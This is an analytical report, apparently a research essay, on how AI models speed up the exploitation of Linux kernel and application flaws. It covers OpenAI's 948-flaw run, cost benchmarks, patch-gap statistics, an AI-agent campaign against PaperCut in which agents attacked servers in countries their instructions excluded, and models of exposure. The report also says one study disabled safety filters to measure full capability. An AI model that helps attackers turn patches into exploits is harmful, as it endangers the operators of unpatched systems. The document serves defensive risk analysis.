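The model in this test had to search for the flaws instead of starting from their fixes, so the test does not measure how fast a model can turn a patch into an exploit. Prompt patching also cannot protect against a flaw that has no fix yet. The search can be short. According to The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*, the researchers who discovered Copy Fail had pointed a model at the kernel for "about an hour".

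The two kinds of work are still connected, because each fix for a new flaw opens another patch gap. If the kernel project fixes most of the 948, attackers will be able to read hundreds more fixes for flaws that a model has already shown to be exploitable.

Many of the 948 flaws were not entirely new either. By the end of the run, 299 of them, about a third, were under public discussion. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the same share. Developers had merged fixes for 61 and were preparing patches for another 43, partly through independent work. Because these groups may overlap with the 299, between 545 and 649 of the flaws had no public discussion and no fix merged or in preparation.

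For those flaws, OpenAI may have been the first to know. For the 299, an attacker could have started from the public discussion, much as one might start from a patch. (Whether a rumour alone is enough to find a flaw again is a question for later, because it affects how long an embargo can last.)

### What an exploit costs

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives OpenAI's average cost as about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. That covers the search, validation, exploit and proposed patch, so the exploit alone must have cost less.

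The cost per flaw has fallen quickly. In July 2026, a similar run with GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October model found more than five times as many flaws at about 40% of the cost per flaw, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. Some of the difference could come from changes to OpenAI's system rather than the model.

The main tests compare as follows:

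| Test | Starting point | What counted as success | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | CVE description | Exploit | 13 of 15 | Not given | Not given |
| CVE-GENIE, 2025 | CVE entry | Hidden secret retrieved | 51% of 841 | Not given | $2.77 per flaw |
| Pu and colleagues | Kernel fix | Kernel crash | 56 of 100 | 12 minutes (average success) | $7 per success, with failures |
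| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Input that triggers the flaw | Code run with forbidden privileges, defences off | 120 of 898 (kernel: 22 of 193) | 50 minutes (average success) | $259 per success, with failures |
| Shehada and Qian | Kernel fix | Full control of Android, defences on | 17 of 152 | 14.3 hours (median success) | $1,692 per success, with failures |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Linux kernel code | Full control of Linux, defences on | 948 flaws | 10 days for the whole run | $1,279 per flaw |

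Shehada and Qian spent about 240 times as much per verified exploit as Pu and colleagues spent per crash. The $2.49 figure is the cost of a crash, so it is far too low as an estimate for an AI-written exploit.

Three differences may explain why exploiting a known flaw on Android cost more than finding and exploiting a new one on Linux. OpenAI had a newer model than Shehada and Qian, and Android's restrictions make exploits harder to write. A model that searches the whole kernel can also exploit whichever flaws turn out to be easy, whereas Shehada and Qian had to pay for failed attempts at flaws they had chosen in advance.

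These costs cover only the use of the models, not the salaries of the people who designed the systems or the price of the computers used for testing. The first attacker to build such a system would pay considerably more, but could then reuse it for each new fix.

Radar Digital reports that OpenAI wants defenders to combine automated discovery and patch writing with human review, to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Human review is still slow, because OpenAI's researchers have to check each result before sending it to the kernel's maintainers. At the time of the announcement, they had forwarded hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious.

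### Conditions missing from the tests

Few of these tests involve hypervisors. Carlini and colleagues describe one case, from April 2026, in which Mythos Preview found a guest-to-host flaw in virtual machine software that companies use in production. The flaw could easily have crashed the host, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. By the autumn, the finders of PwnEscape had taken over a test host with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, although people directed the work. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the figures for kernels are not a sound substitute for an agent host that gives each customer a virtual machine.

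The test machines were also unusually easy to attack because the model knew which kernel they ran and could practise on a copy, restarting it after every crash. An attacker can do the same if the host runs a standard distribution kernel. This is harder if the operator builds its own kernel, as Cloudflare and OVHcloud do, because the attacker may not know exactly what is in it.

The studies tested the models against defences built into the kernel, such as randomised memory addresses, but not against a security team or monitoring software that might notice an attack on a live server. Even an exploit that works nine times out of ten will sometimes fail, and a failure can crash the machine. An operator who investigates unexplained crashes might spot the attempt, though perhaps only after the same attacker had succeeded elsewhere.

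Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters off, under programmes that AI companies offer to approved security researchers. With OpenAI's default filters on and the same ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. The main results therefore measure what the models can do without filters, which may be more than a customer with an ordinary account could get from them.

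Filters of that kind don't affect someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The open-weight model in ExploitGym, GLM-5.1, exploited four ordinary programs and no kernel flaws. But that result dates from May 2026. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that by the end of August a criminal was using an open-weight model to exploit two flaws in print-management software four days after their disclosure. Application flaws are generally easier to exploit than kernel flaws, and there seems to be no public test of a late-2026 open-weight model on the Linux kernel. Such a test would be a better guide to what criminals can do than another test of an unreleased model.

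The studies of known flaws also used fixes that were often months or years old. A more direct test would give a model each new kernel fix on the day it appears and record whether the exploit or the distribution's package is ready first.

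## Are real attacks coming sooner, and is AI the cause?

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner than they did a few years ago, but most of that change came before AI models could write useful exploits. The best-documented case of an attacker using AI to turn a patch into a mass attack dates from August 2026. The attacker targeted print-management software, which is much easier to attack than a kernel.

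### How an average can be negative

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes the best-known series on the mean number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It then fell to 44 days, 32 days, 5 days in 2023 and about −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

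A flaw has a negative time to exploit if attackers used it before the patch came out. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, one 60 days before its patch, another 10 days before, and the other three 5, 10 and 20 days after. The mean time to exploit is −7 days, even though attackers exploited most of the flaws after the patch. The median is 5 days.

Kutscher takes the −7 to mean that exploitation happens "routinely" before a patch is released. That may be true, but the mean can't show it, because a few zero-days that attackers used for months can outweigh many ordinary cases. The mean combines two groups:

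mean = *pZ* + (1 − *p*)*N*

Here *p* is the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days, *Z* is the mean for zero-days (a negative number) and *N* is the mean for n-days. If *Z* is −20 days and *N* is 20 days, the overall mean is 4 days when 40% of the flaws are zero-days. It falls to −7 days when 67.5% are zero-days, even though attackers exploit patched flaws no faster than before.

Operators need to know *N*, because faster patching can prevent only the attacks that come after a patch is released. They can't work out from the overall mean how quickly to install one.

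Attacks in recent years also seem to have come sooner than they did because the slowest ones are missing from the data. Fragnesia entered the KEV catalogue 168 days after disclosure, so a count that ended in the summer of 2026 would have left it out. Better detection could have a similar effect. When investigators find an earlier attack in old logs, the date of the first known attack becomes earlier, and companies probably keep more of those logs than they did in 2018.

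### Why the published figures disagree

VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reports the share of those flaws that attackers used on or before the day the CVE was published. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives the time until a flaw enters CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock ends | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
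| Mandiant, mean | Patch release | First known attack | About −1 day | −7 days |
| VulnCheck, share attacked by publication day | CVE publication | First known attack | 23.6% | About 29% |
| Rapid7, median | CVE publication | KEV listing | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7, mean | CVE publication | KEV listing | 61 days | 28.5 days |

For 2025, one company's mean time to exploitation is −7 days and Rapid7's is 28.5. Most of the difference comes from the event each company uses as the end point. Rapid7 measures to the date CISA lists a flaw, and CISA lists only flaws that already have a CVE number, so Rapid7's figure can hardly fall below zero. It can also fall because CISA is working faster, even if attackers are not.

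CISA added half of the listed flaws to its catalogue within five days of publication. It added a few many months after publication, which is why Rapid7's mean is far above its median.

VulnCheck's share is less sensitive to extreme cases, because an attack 200 days before publication counts the same as one on the day itself. But it depends on when the CVE is published, which for Linux can be weeks after a patch exists. Copy Fail, for example, received its CVE number 21 days after the upstream fix, and VulnCheck would have counted an attack during those three weeks as "before publication".

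All four figures moved in the same direction between 2024 and 2025, which is better evidence of faster attacks than any one figure alone. But the figures are not fully independent, because they all rely on attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cited an average time to exploit of under 20 hours from a website called the Zero Day Clock. Help Net Security repeated the figure in *The exploit gap is closing* but warned that it might not be very relevant, and referred readers to a critic's explanation. An average like this is of little use to an operator who doesn't know which flaws it includes and when the timing starts.

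### Most of the fall came before capable agents

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024. AI models are unlikely to have caused the earlier drop. In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit some known flaws from their descriptions, but even much later models failed on most kernel flaws.

Mandiant doesn't blame AI for the 2025 figure either. Kutscher reports that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their work, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

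Kutscher links the negative mean to espionage groups that attack routers, VPN devices and other network equipment. These devices usually can't run standard security monitoring software, so an attacker can use an unknown flaw for a long time before anyone notices. More attacks of this kind would lower the mean even if the attackers didn't use AI.

Criminals have also become faster by dividing up the work. In 2022, the median time between one group breaking into a network and a second group taking over was more than 8 hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group often installed the second group's tools during the break-in. This figure measures time after an attacker is inside, so it is different from time to exploit, though people sometimes quote the two together.

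At least two groups exploited a 2025 SharePoint flaw before Microsoft's patch, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security. Mandiant's measure uses only the date of the first attack, so the flaw has a negative time to exploit and the later attacks don't affect the figure. An organisation that patched at once could still have avoided attacks by the three later groups.

### More n-day attacks in 2026

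The statistics for 2026 are more consistent with a role for AI. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main counts:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
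| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

If the zero-days are part of the same totals, attackers exploited about 31 n-days in 2025 (about 2.6 a month) and 53 in the first eight months of 2026 (about 6.6 a month). Zero-days fell from roughly three-quarters of exploited flaws to five-eighths. This smaller share could raise the mean time to exploit in 2026 even if attackers exploit each new patch faster than before.

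Google's researchers think it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and public exploit code than to search for new zero-days. The headline of Greig (2026), in *Google*, states more definitely that AI is fuelling exploitation. Google's counts fit that explanation, but they don't record how attackers wrote their exploits.

Part of the increase may come from more flaws being disclosed. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. The share for 2025 would be similar, about 0.21%, if each month of that year had as many disclosures as January 2026. The 2026 share will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed that summer.

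AI may be responsible for some of that supply. A flaw in BeyondTrust, a product for remote access to company systems, became public because a defender's AI research agent, Hacktron, found it. Greig reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. Those attackers may or may not have used AI.

The flaws that AI finds are also more useful to attackers. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because research programmes tend to use AI to check sensitive software. CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, so the comparison misses many of them.

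### Kernel flaws are mostly a second step

An average for all software is a poor guide to kernels. According to Greig, attackers concentrate on devices at the edge of a network and on business services exposed to the internet. Edge and security devices alone account for 14% of the flaws exploited from January to August 2026. Attackers can reach these products from anywhere, whereas they usually need access to a machine before they can use a local kernel flaw.

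Public statistics can easily miss that second step. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. That figure covers only how they got in, so if an attacker logs in with a stolen password and then uses a kernel flaw to take full control, the intrusion is counted under stolen passwords.

Many attackers don't need a kernel flaw, because the program they break into already has full control of the machine. This reduces the number of kernel attacks on ordinary company servers, but it is weak evidence that agent hosts are safe, because a kernel flaw may be the only flaw an attacker needs there.

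### PaperCut

The clearest evidence of AI use in real attacks comes from a campaign against PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. Two security companies investigated the campaign directly. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes the attacker activity the company observed, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* analyses files recovered from the attacker's project.

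| Time in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut releases emergency patches for two flaws |
| 31 August | The attacker starts work in an empty workspace |
| Just under 4 hours later | The attacker runs code on the first real victim's server |
| About 2 hours after that | The attacker controls a victim's entire Windows network |
| Full campaign | The attacker compromises at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
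| By 9 September | GreyNoise has counted 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries |

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's Codex software directed the model's work. Blackpoint Cyber found that the project began by comparing patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, and within hours had produced a tool for testing many servers at once.

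Roughly four days passed between the patch and the first victim, but the AI-assisted work took less than four hours. The rest of the time, the attacker was doing something else or perhaps hadn't heard of the flaws. Someone who watched for new patches and started immediately could presumably have attacked on 27 August.

Other attackers exploited the PaperCut flaws before the AI campaign began. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* describes the flaws as already under attack when PaperCut patched them, and Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, calls them zero-days. Their time to exploit was therefore already zero or negative. Mandiant's measure would count those earlier attacks but not the AI campaign, which reached 395 organisations.

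The earlier attacks also make it harder to judge how much the model contributed, because descriptions of the flaws may already have been circulating. It is unclear how long a skilled person would have needed for the same job, but experienced attackers have for many years turned patches for ordinary web applications like PaperCut into exploits within days. The 26-second burst is less remarkable than it sounds, because once someone has written an exploit, a conventional program can use it to attack many servers at once.

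AI seems to have sped up the preparation. In four hours one afternoon, the attacker wrote and tested the exploits, built a practice network and compiled lists of targets. A person working alone would struggle to do all of that so quickly, although a well-staffed criminal group might manage it.

The agents were less successful once they had broken in. They collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but GreyNoise saw the attacker gain control of the whole Windows network at only 12 organisations. That number could have grown, because the attacker had not yet returned to many of the victims. In at least one case, a web firewall stopped the attack.

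The attacker also did not fully control the agents. The instructions listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on that list.

A server that had the patch by 30 August was safe from this campaign. Many organisations take longer than that, as Qualys' records showed.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Together they let an attacker run code on a web server without an account. The PHP developers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, and that mass activity began soon after the patches.

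Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, cites Amazon for the early date and reports millions of attempts. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, seems to contradict this. The two may be counting different things, since an automated scanner can make millions of attempts without breaking into many servers.

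The harm investigators have confirmed is smaller but serious. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

The evidence that AI played a part is about researchers' use of it. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company that helped disclose the flaws, said leading AI models had made it much easier to turn the decade-old bug into a working exploit. The attackers may also have used AI, but Amazon's dates are not enough to tell.

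The attacks that started on 17 October began before the patch existed, so the attackers can't have worked from it. They may have found the flaws independently or learned of them while the fix was being prepared. The later wave fits the usual pattern of n-day attacks. AI could have contributed to it, but so could the publicity, which would have encouraged people to write and share exploits in the ordinary way.

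PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that attacks can come before or immediately after a patch, and weak evidence that AI is the reason.

### Google's reports of AI-written exploits

Google reported more direct evidence in May 2026, when its threat researchers described a criminal group that had used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in setting up the attack probably hindered it. Google told the tool's developer, who fixed the flaw.

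In November, Google reported that attackers had successfully used an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that the framework turned flaws into working attacks on its own and that attackers used it against real targets. State-backed groups and criminals were adopting systems of several cooperating AI agents to move through intrusions faster.

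This finding is more relevant to the patch gap than any average, because it concerns the same step that the laboratory studies tested: turning a patch into an exploit. In the PaperCut case, one attacker used AI to do this. A framework built for the purpose suggests that attackers expect to do it again with each new patch.

To compare the framework with patch latency, an operator would need to know how many hours it takes after each patch and which kinds of software it can handle, because a tool that works well on web applications might fail on almost every kernel flaw.

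Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes the move towards autonomous attacks and promotes Google's AI defence product on the same page. GreyNoise, Blackpoint, Rapid7 and Mandiant sell security services too. This is no reason to reject their observations, which few others could make, but these companies gain little from publishing cases where AI made no difference.

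### Reasons for doubt

Security veterans have heard similar warnings before. Metasploit, a free toolkit that packages exploits for known flaws, appeared in 2003 and raised fears that it would let unskilled people carry out serious attacks. It did make attacks easier, but defenders also used it to test their own systems, and it became a standard security tool.

The comparison with Metasploit is only partly reassuring. Someone had to write each exploit before others could use it, which took time and skill. AI models can also shorten that stage, so defenders may have less time to react than they did then.

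Sceptics can also point to investigations in which people still carried out the decisive steps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to search for targets, gather exploit tools and start attacks without human intervention. But the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual exploitation.

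Outsiders can't easily check how much of an attack AI carried out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that some security experts doubted the account. The PaperCut evidence is stronger on this point because two companies studied the campaign separately and one had the attacker's files.

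The sceptics' best argument is probably that attackers only ever use a small share of flaws. If only one flaw in 431 leads to a known attack, an organisation that treats every new CVE as an emergency will waste most of its effort and may delay the few fixes that matter.

However, that share reflects which flaws attackers have chosen to exploit so far. They ignore some flaws because an exploit would be useless, and others because writing one would take too long. If exploits took less time to write, attackers would start to exploit some of the flaws they now skip for lack of time. The share is also an average over all software, and a flaw that gives control of a shared kernel is more useful to an attacker than a typical one.

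### No confirmed AI-written kernel attack

None of these investigations links an attack on a kernel or hypervisor to an AI-written exploit. PaperCut and PHP are applications, BeyondTrust is a remote-access product, and the flaw in Google's May report was in an administration tool.

GreyNoise had been watching the PaperCut attacker's internet address since early July, when someone was using it to attack several products, including Proxmox VE, a platform for running virtual machines. GreyNoise does not link those earlier attacks to AI-written exploits. They also targeted exposed products over the internet, which is a different problem from an attacker breaking out of a customer's virtual machine into its host.

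Among kernel flaws, Copy Fail comes closest to linking AI to real attacks, because its finders used an AI model in their search. But a working exploit was public before CISA confirmed any attacks, so attackers could copy it and didn't need AI to write their own.

The closest hypervisor case to a real AI-assisted attack is PwnEscape, but its finders used GPT-5.6 Sol in Vercel's own challenge, so it was a test. The VMware escape kit was found in a real intrusion, but work on it probably began before models could plausibly have written it.

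An AI-written kernel exploit could already be in use without anyone knowing. Finished exploit code doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. Blackpoint could reconstruct the PaperCut project only because the attacker left the working files in an exposed directory. A more careful attacker would leave investigators with a compromised server and, at best, the exploit.

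## How much exposure remains when exploits arrive faster?

Faster exploits can roughly double the time that a slowly patched server is exposed, but further speedups add little. The remaining exposure depends on how quickly operators patch and how many exploitable flaws there are. A small model shows why, using illustrative inputs because nobody appears to have published a patch half-life for server kernels.

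### Two delays

Suppose that every *h* days, half of the machines still lacking a fix start running it. After *t* days, the share still unpatched is 2^(−*t*/*h*). If a working exploit appears τ days after the patch, the share exposed on that day is 2^(−τ/*h*). Adding up the unpatched share over all later days gives the mean exposed time per machine:

*W* = (*h* / ln 2) · 2^(−τ/*h*)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. Machines patched before the exploit appears count as having zero days of exposure. Of the values for τ below, 32 and 5 days are past annual averages from Mandiant, and 1 day is a guess at what AI could make normal.

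| Patch half-life *h* | Time to exploit τ | Share exposed when the exploit appears | Mean exposed time *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 32 days | 48% | 20.7 days |
| 30 days | 5 days | 89% | 38.6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 98% | 42.3 days |
| 15 days | 1 day | 95% | 20.7 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | 79% | 3.4 days |

With a half-life of 30 days, the drop in time to exploit from 32 days to 5 adds about 18 days of exposure, and the drop from 5 days to 1 adds less than 4. An exploit that arrives a day sooner adds at most a day of exposure, and few days remain to cut. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives a median time to exploit of zero for 2025 and early 2026, based on data where an exploit on the day of disclosure counts as zero days. Replacing one day with zero in the model raises *W* only from 42.3 to 43.3 days.

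Shortening the half-life has no such limit on its effect. Halving it from 30 days to 15 exactly offsets the exposure added when the time to exploit drops from 32 days to 1. Cutting it to 3 days removes more than nine-tenths of the exposure.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. They assumed a half-life of about 100 days and let the chance that an exploit exists grow over time. At past exploit speeds, the share of systems that attackers could exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. When they varied each delay, they found that writing patches instantly made little difference, because deploying them takes much longer. Deploying patches five times faster helped more, even when exploits were instant.

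### Attacks before a patch is available

If attackers have an exploit *L* days before the patch, every machine is exposed throughout that time, and *W* becomes *L* + *h*/ln 2. With a lead of 7 days, the mean is 50.3 days for a half-life of 30 days and 11.3 days for a half-life of 3 days. Faster patching cannot remove the first 7 days. If the folder dates in the ESXi escape kit are roughly right, its developers had a lead of about a year. That would be far longer than the 39 days an operator would save by cutting the patching half-life from 30 days to 3.

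A fix that is public upstream but not yet packaged has almost the same effect. Canonical started its early release cycle for Copy Fail 32 days after the upstream fix. If an attacker had written an exploit one day after that fix, and operators could start patching on day 32, the mean exposed time would be 74 days with a half-life of 30 days, and 35 days with a half-life of 3 days. The operator that reboots quickly would spend nearly all of its exposed time waiting for the distribution to release the fix.

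Android phones show the same initial wait. Shehada and Qian found eight combinations of flaw and phone in which a patch eventually arrived. None arrived within 60 days of the upstream fix, and half took more than 180 days. If the number of unpatched cases had halved steadily every 180 days, one or two of the eight would have been patched by day 60. Eight cases are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect an initial wait when several companies must handle a fix in turn.

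The starting date also changes how many combinations seem exposed. In the same study, 397 combinations had some exposure when measured from the upstream fix, but only 188 did when measured from the CVE's publication.

### More flaws

A machine's exposure also depends on how often new flaws appear. If λ exploitable flaws become public each year and each leaves a machine exposed for an average of *W* days, the machine has on average

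λ*W* / 365

flaws open at once. The same rule gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay. With 12 flaws a year, the average is 1.27 when *W* is 38.6 days and 0.11 when *W* is 3.4 days. If the flaws also arrive at random and independently, the chance of having at least one open at a given moment is about 72% in the first case and 11% in the second.

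The value of 12 is only an example. λ should include only the flaws that an attacker could exploit on a particular kind of machine, which are far fewer than all kernel CVEs. Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits covered 33 months of CVEs, or about six a year, and they would probably have found more with a larger budget. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, reports 26 successful privilege escalation exploits in Google's KernelCTF programme during 2026.

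The same report shows how much λ depends on a machine's configuration. Of OpenAI's 948 exploits, only 21 gave full control in KernelCTF's hardened environment, which leaves less of the kernel open to attack.

AI can also raise λ by finding more flaws, which can increase exposure as much as faster exploits do. With 12 flaws a year, a half-life of 30 days and exploits that arrive after 32 days, a machine has 0.68 flaws open on average. Exploits that arrive after one day would raise that to 1.39. Doubling the number of flaws, with exploits still arriving after 32 days, would raise it to 1.36. Both changes together would raise it to 2.78.

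Finding more flaws could increase exposure more than speeding up exploits could. Even instant exploits would raise the average only to 1.42, whereas the number of flaws found could increase many times over. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports on a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which CVEs per kernel release rise from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Many of those are minor bugs, so λ has probably not risen by the same factor.

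As an extreme case, suppose the kernel project published fixes for OpenAI's 948 flaws evenly over one year, and attackers wrote an exploit for each within a day. A machine with a patching half-life of 30 days would have, on average, about 110 unpatched flaws with exploits at any time. With a half-life of 3 days, it would have about nine. If only 21 of the 948 flaws could be exploited on that machine, the averages would be 2.4 and 0.2.

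### Will the flaws run out?

Finding and fixing flaws should eventually leave fewer for attackers. That would make the rise in λ temporary, but earlier evidence that flaws become scarcer in this way is weak. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods.

Lohn and Jackson describe the discovery rate after time *t* as *Ct*^(−α), where *C* sets the initial rate and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. If α is above 1, discoveries soon nearly stop. They found α values of 2 to 4 for a simple automated method that feeds altered data into a program. For people in a bug bounty programme, α was about 0.4, so discoveries slow down but the total keeps growing. Nobody seems to have measured α for current AI models on the kernel. OpenAI's October run exploited far more flaws than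 its July run, so a better model can more than make up for the flaws already removed.

Developers also introduce new flaws as they change software, so *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a supply of hidden flaws that is continually replenished. In this model, if AI finds flaws faster than an organisation can fix them, the backlog grows and staff become worse at identifying the urgent ones. Faghani tested this only in a simulation with invented inputs, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the effect would be.

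A growing workload can also lengthen *h*. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat patching as a queue in which the average time to clear a flaw is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). A team that can fix ten flaws a month and receives eight takes half a month on average to clear a flaw. If it receives nine, the average doubles to a month. The model fits engineers preparing fixes better than it fits reboots, because one reboot installs every waiting fix.

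Defenders can use AI to work faster too. In the small model, if attackers and defenders both become four times faster and the number of flaws also quadruples, λ*W* stays the same. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds the same balance. In its example, the expected size of the attack surface rises from 42% to 81% when only attackers become faster. Cosandal and colleagues show that the balance can fail when attackers attract other attackers. In their example, AI improves patching enough, but defenders still discover flaws too slowly, so equal improvement on both sides leaves defenders worse off.

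### Patching slows down

Steady halving is a poor description of how many groups of machines are patched. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) repeatedly tested 891 web servers after the disclosure of a flaw in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, in July 2002. The percentage still vulnerable after *t* days closely followed

*V* = 36*e*^(−0.11*t*) + 60

The first term halves about every 6 days, but the constant term stays at 60. Administrators who were going to patch did so within three weeks, and the rest did nothing. If this curve had continued for a year and an exploit had appeared after one day, the average server would have been exposed for 221 days. The constant term accounts for 218 of those days. An operator who calculated a half-life using only the administrators who patched quickly would miss nearly all the exposure.

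After 45 days, the Slapper worm began to attack the flaw. Many of the remaining administrators then patched, and the vulnerable share fell towards about 32%. Rescorla inferred that administrators formed three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch on disclosure, those who wait for an exploit, and those who never patch.

The middle group is a problem for the model's assumption that *h* does not depend on τ. If exploits became public sooner, these administrators would presumably patch sooner, which would cancel some of the added exposure. But they would have no such warning if attackers kept an exploit secret.

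The counts of vulnerable ESXi servers from Shadowserver's scans also fell quickly at first and then slowed. CRN reported a drop from about 41,450 to 37,300 in the first days of March 2025. If that was a single day's progress, it implies a half-life of less than a week. But SecurityWeek still reported more than 30,000 possibly vulnerable servers on 8 January 2026, 309 days after the first count. Over the whole period, the half-life is

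*h* = 309 × ln 2 / ln(41,450 / 30,000) ≈ 660 days

Starting from the second count instead gives a half-life of about 980 days. Both figures are only as reliable as the counts, and another scanning company, Netlas, found only about 7,000 affected servers when Shadowserver found 41,000. A scan that misses the same share of servers every time would still give the right half-life, but a change of method between counts would distort it.

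### Batches and neglected machines

Large operators patch many machines at once. Two sudden drops in Rescorla's data came when the hosting companies SecureSites and Verio each updated a large group of servers. After 27 days, 15% of the servers at Verio were still vulnerable, compared with 71% at providers with one to four servers in the sample. A third company, Alabanza, had patched none of its servers by then, so an average across hosting companies would have been a poor guide to its customers' exposure. Alabanza patched all its servers after the worm appeared.

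Patching in batches can also avoid the long tail of unpatched servers that steady halving leaves. If an exploit appeared one day into Cloudflare's 28-day reboot cycle, servers would be exposed for an average of 13 days, compared with 19 under steady halving with the same 14-day half-life. If the exploit took 32 days to appear, every server would already be patched, while a fifth would still be exposed under steady halving.

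A machine that lacks one fix often lacks several, so flaws are not independent either. In March 2025, SecurityWeek noted that ESXi servers vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224 were probably also vulnerable to the two flaws disclosed with it, since all three affect the same versions. An average of 1.27 open flaws per machine could therefore mean that a neglected quarter of machines have about five each and the rest have none. A randomly chosen machine would then have a 25% chance of having an open flaw, not 72%.

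Flaws also arrive unevenly. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes bursts of new flaws, long backlogs and a few repairs that take far longer than the rest. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia all became public within about two weeks, whereas an annual average of λ = 12 would spread them over three months.

### When attacks happen

*W* counts every exposed day equally, but attackers are more active on some days than others. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) used reports to CERT, a US centre for security incidents, to track three flaws in internet software from the late 1990s. In each case a patch was available at least a month before anyone reported an intrusion, and intrusions became widespread after someone packaged the exploit in a script that unskilled attackers could run.

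One of the flaws was in phf, a program supplied with common web servers. Its fix came out in February 1996 and the first script in June. Intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. An administrator who patched within a month would have avoided almost all the reported intrusions. If exploits now follow a patch within a day, the same administrator would be exposed for most of that month. However, Arbaugh and colleagues relied on voluntary reports, so earlier intrusions may have gone unreported.

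*A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that total reported incidents for these flaws grew roughly with the square root of time, so about half of the first year's incidents happened in the first three months. If attacks on unpatched kernels followed the same pattern, cutting the half-life from 30 days to 3 would reduce successful attacks by a factor of about 4, even though *W* would fall by a factor of 12. The benefit could be larger, because part of the slowdown in the 1990s presumably came from patching.

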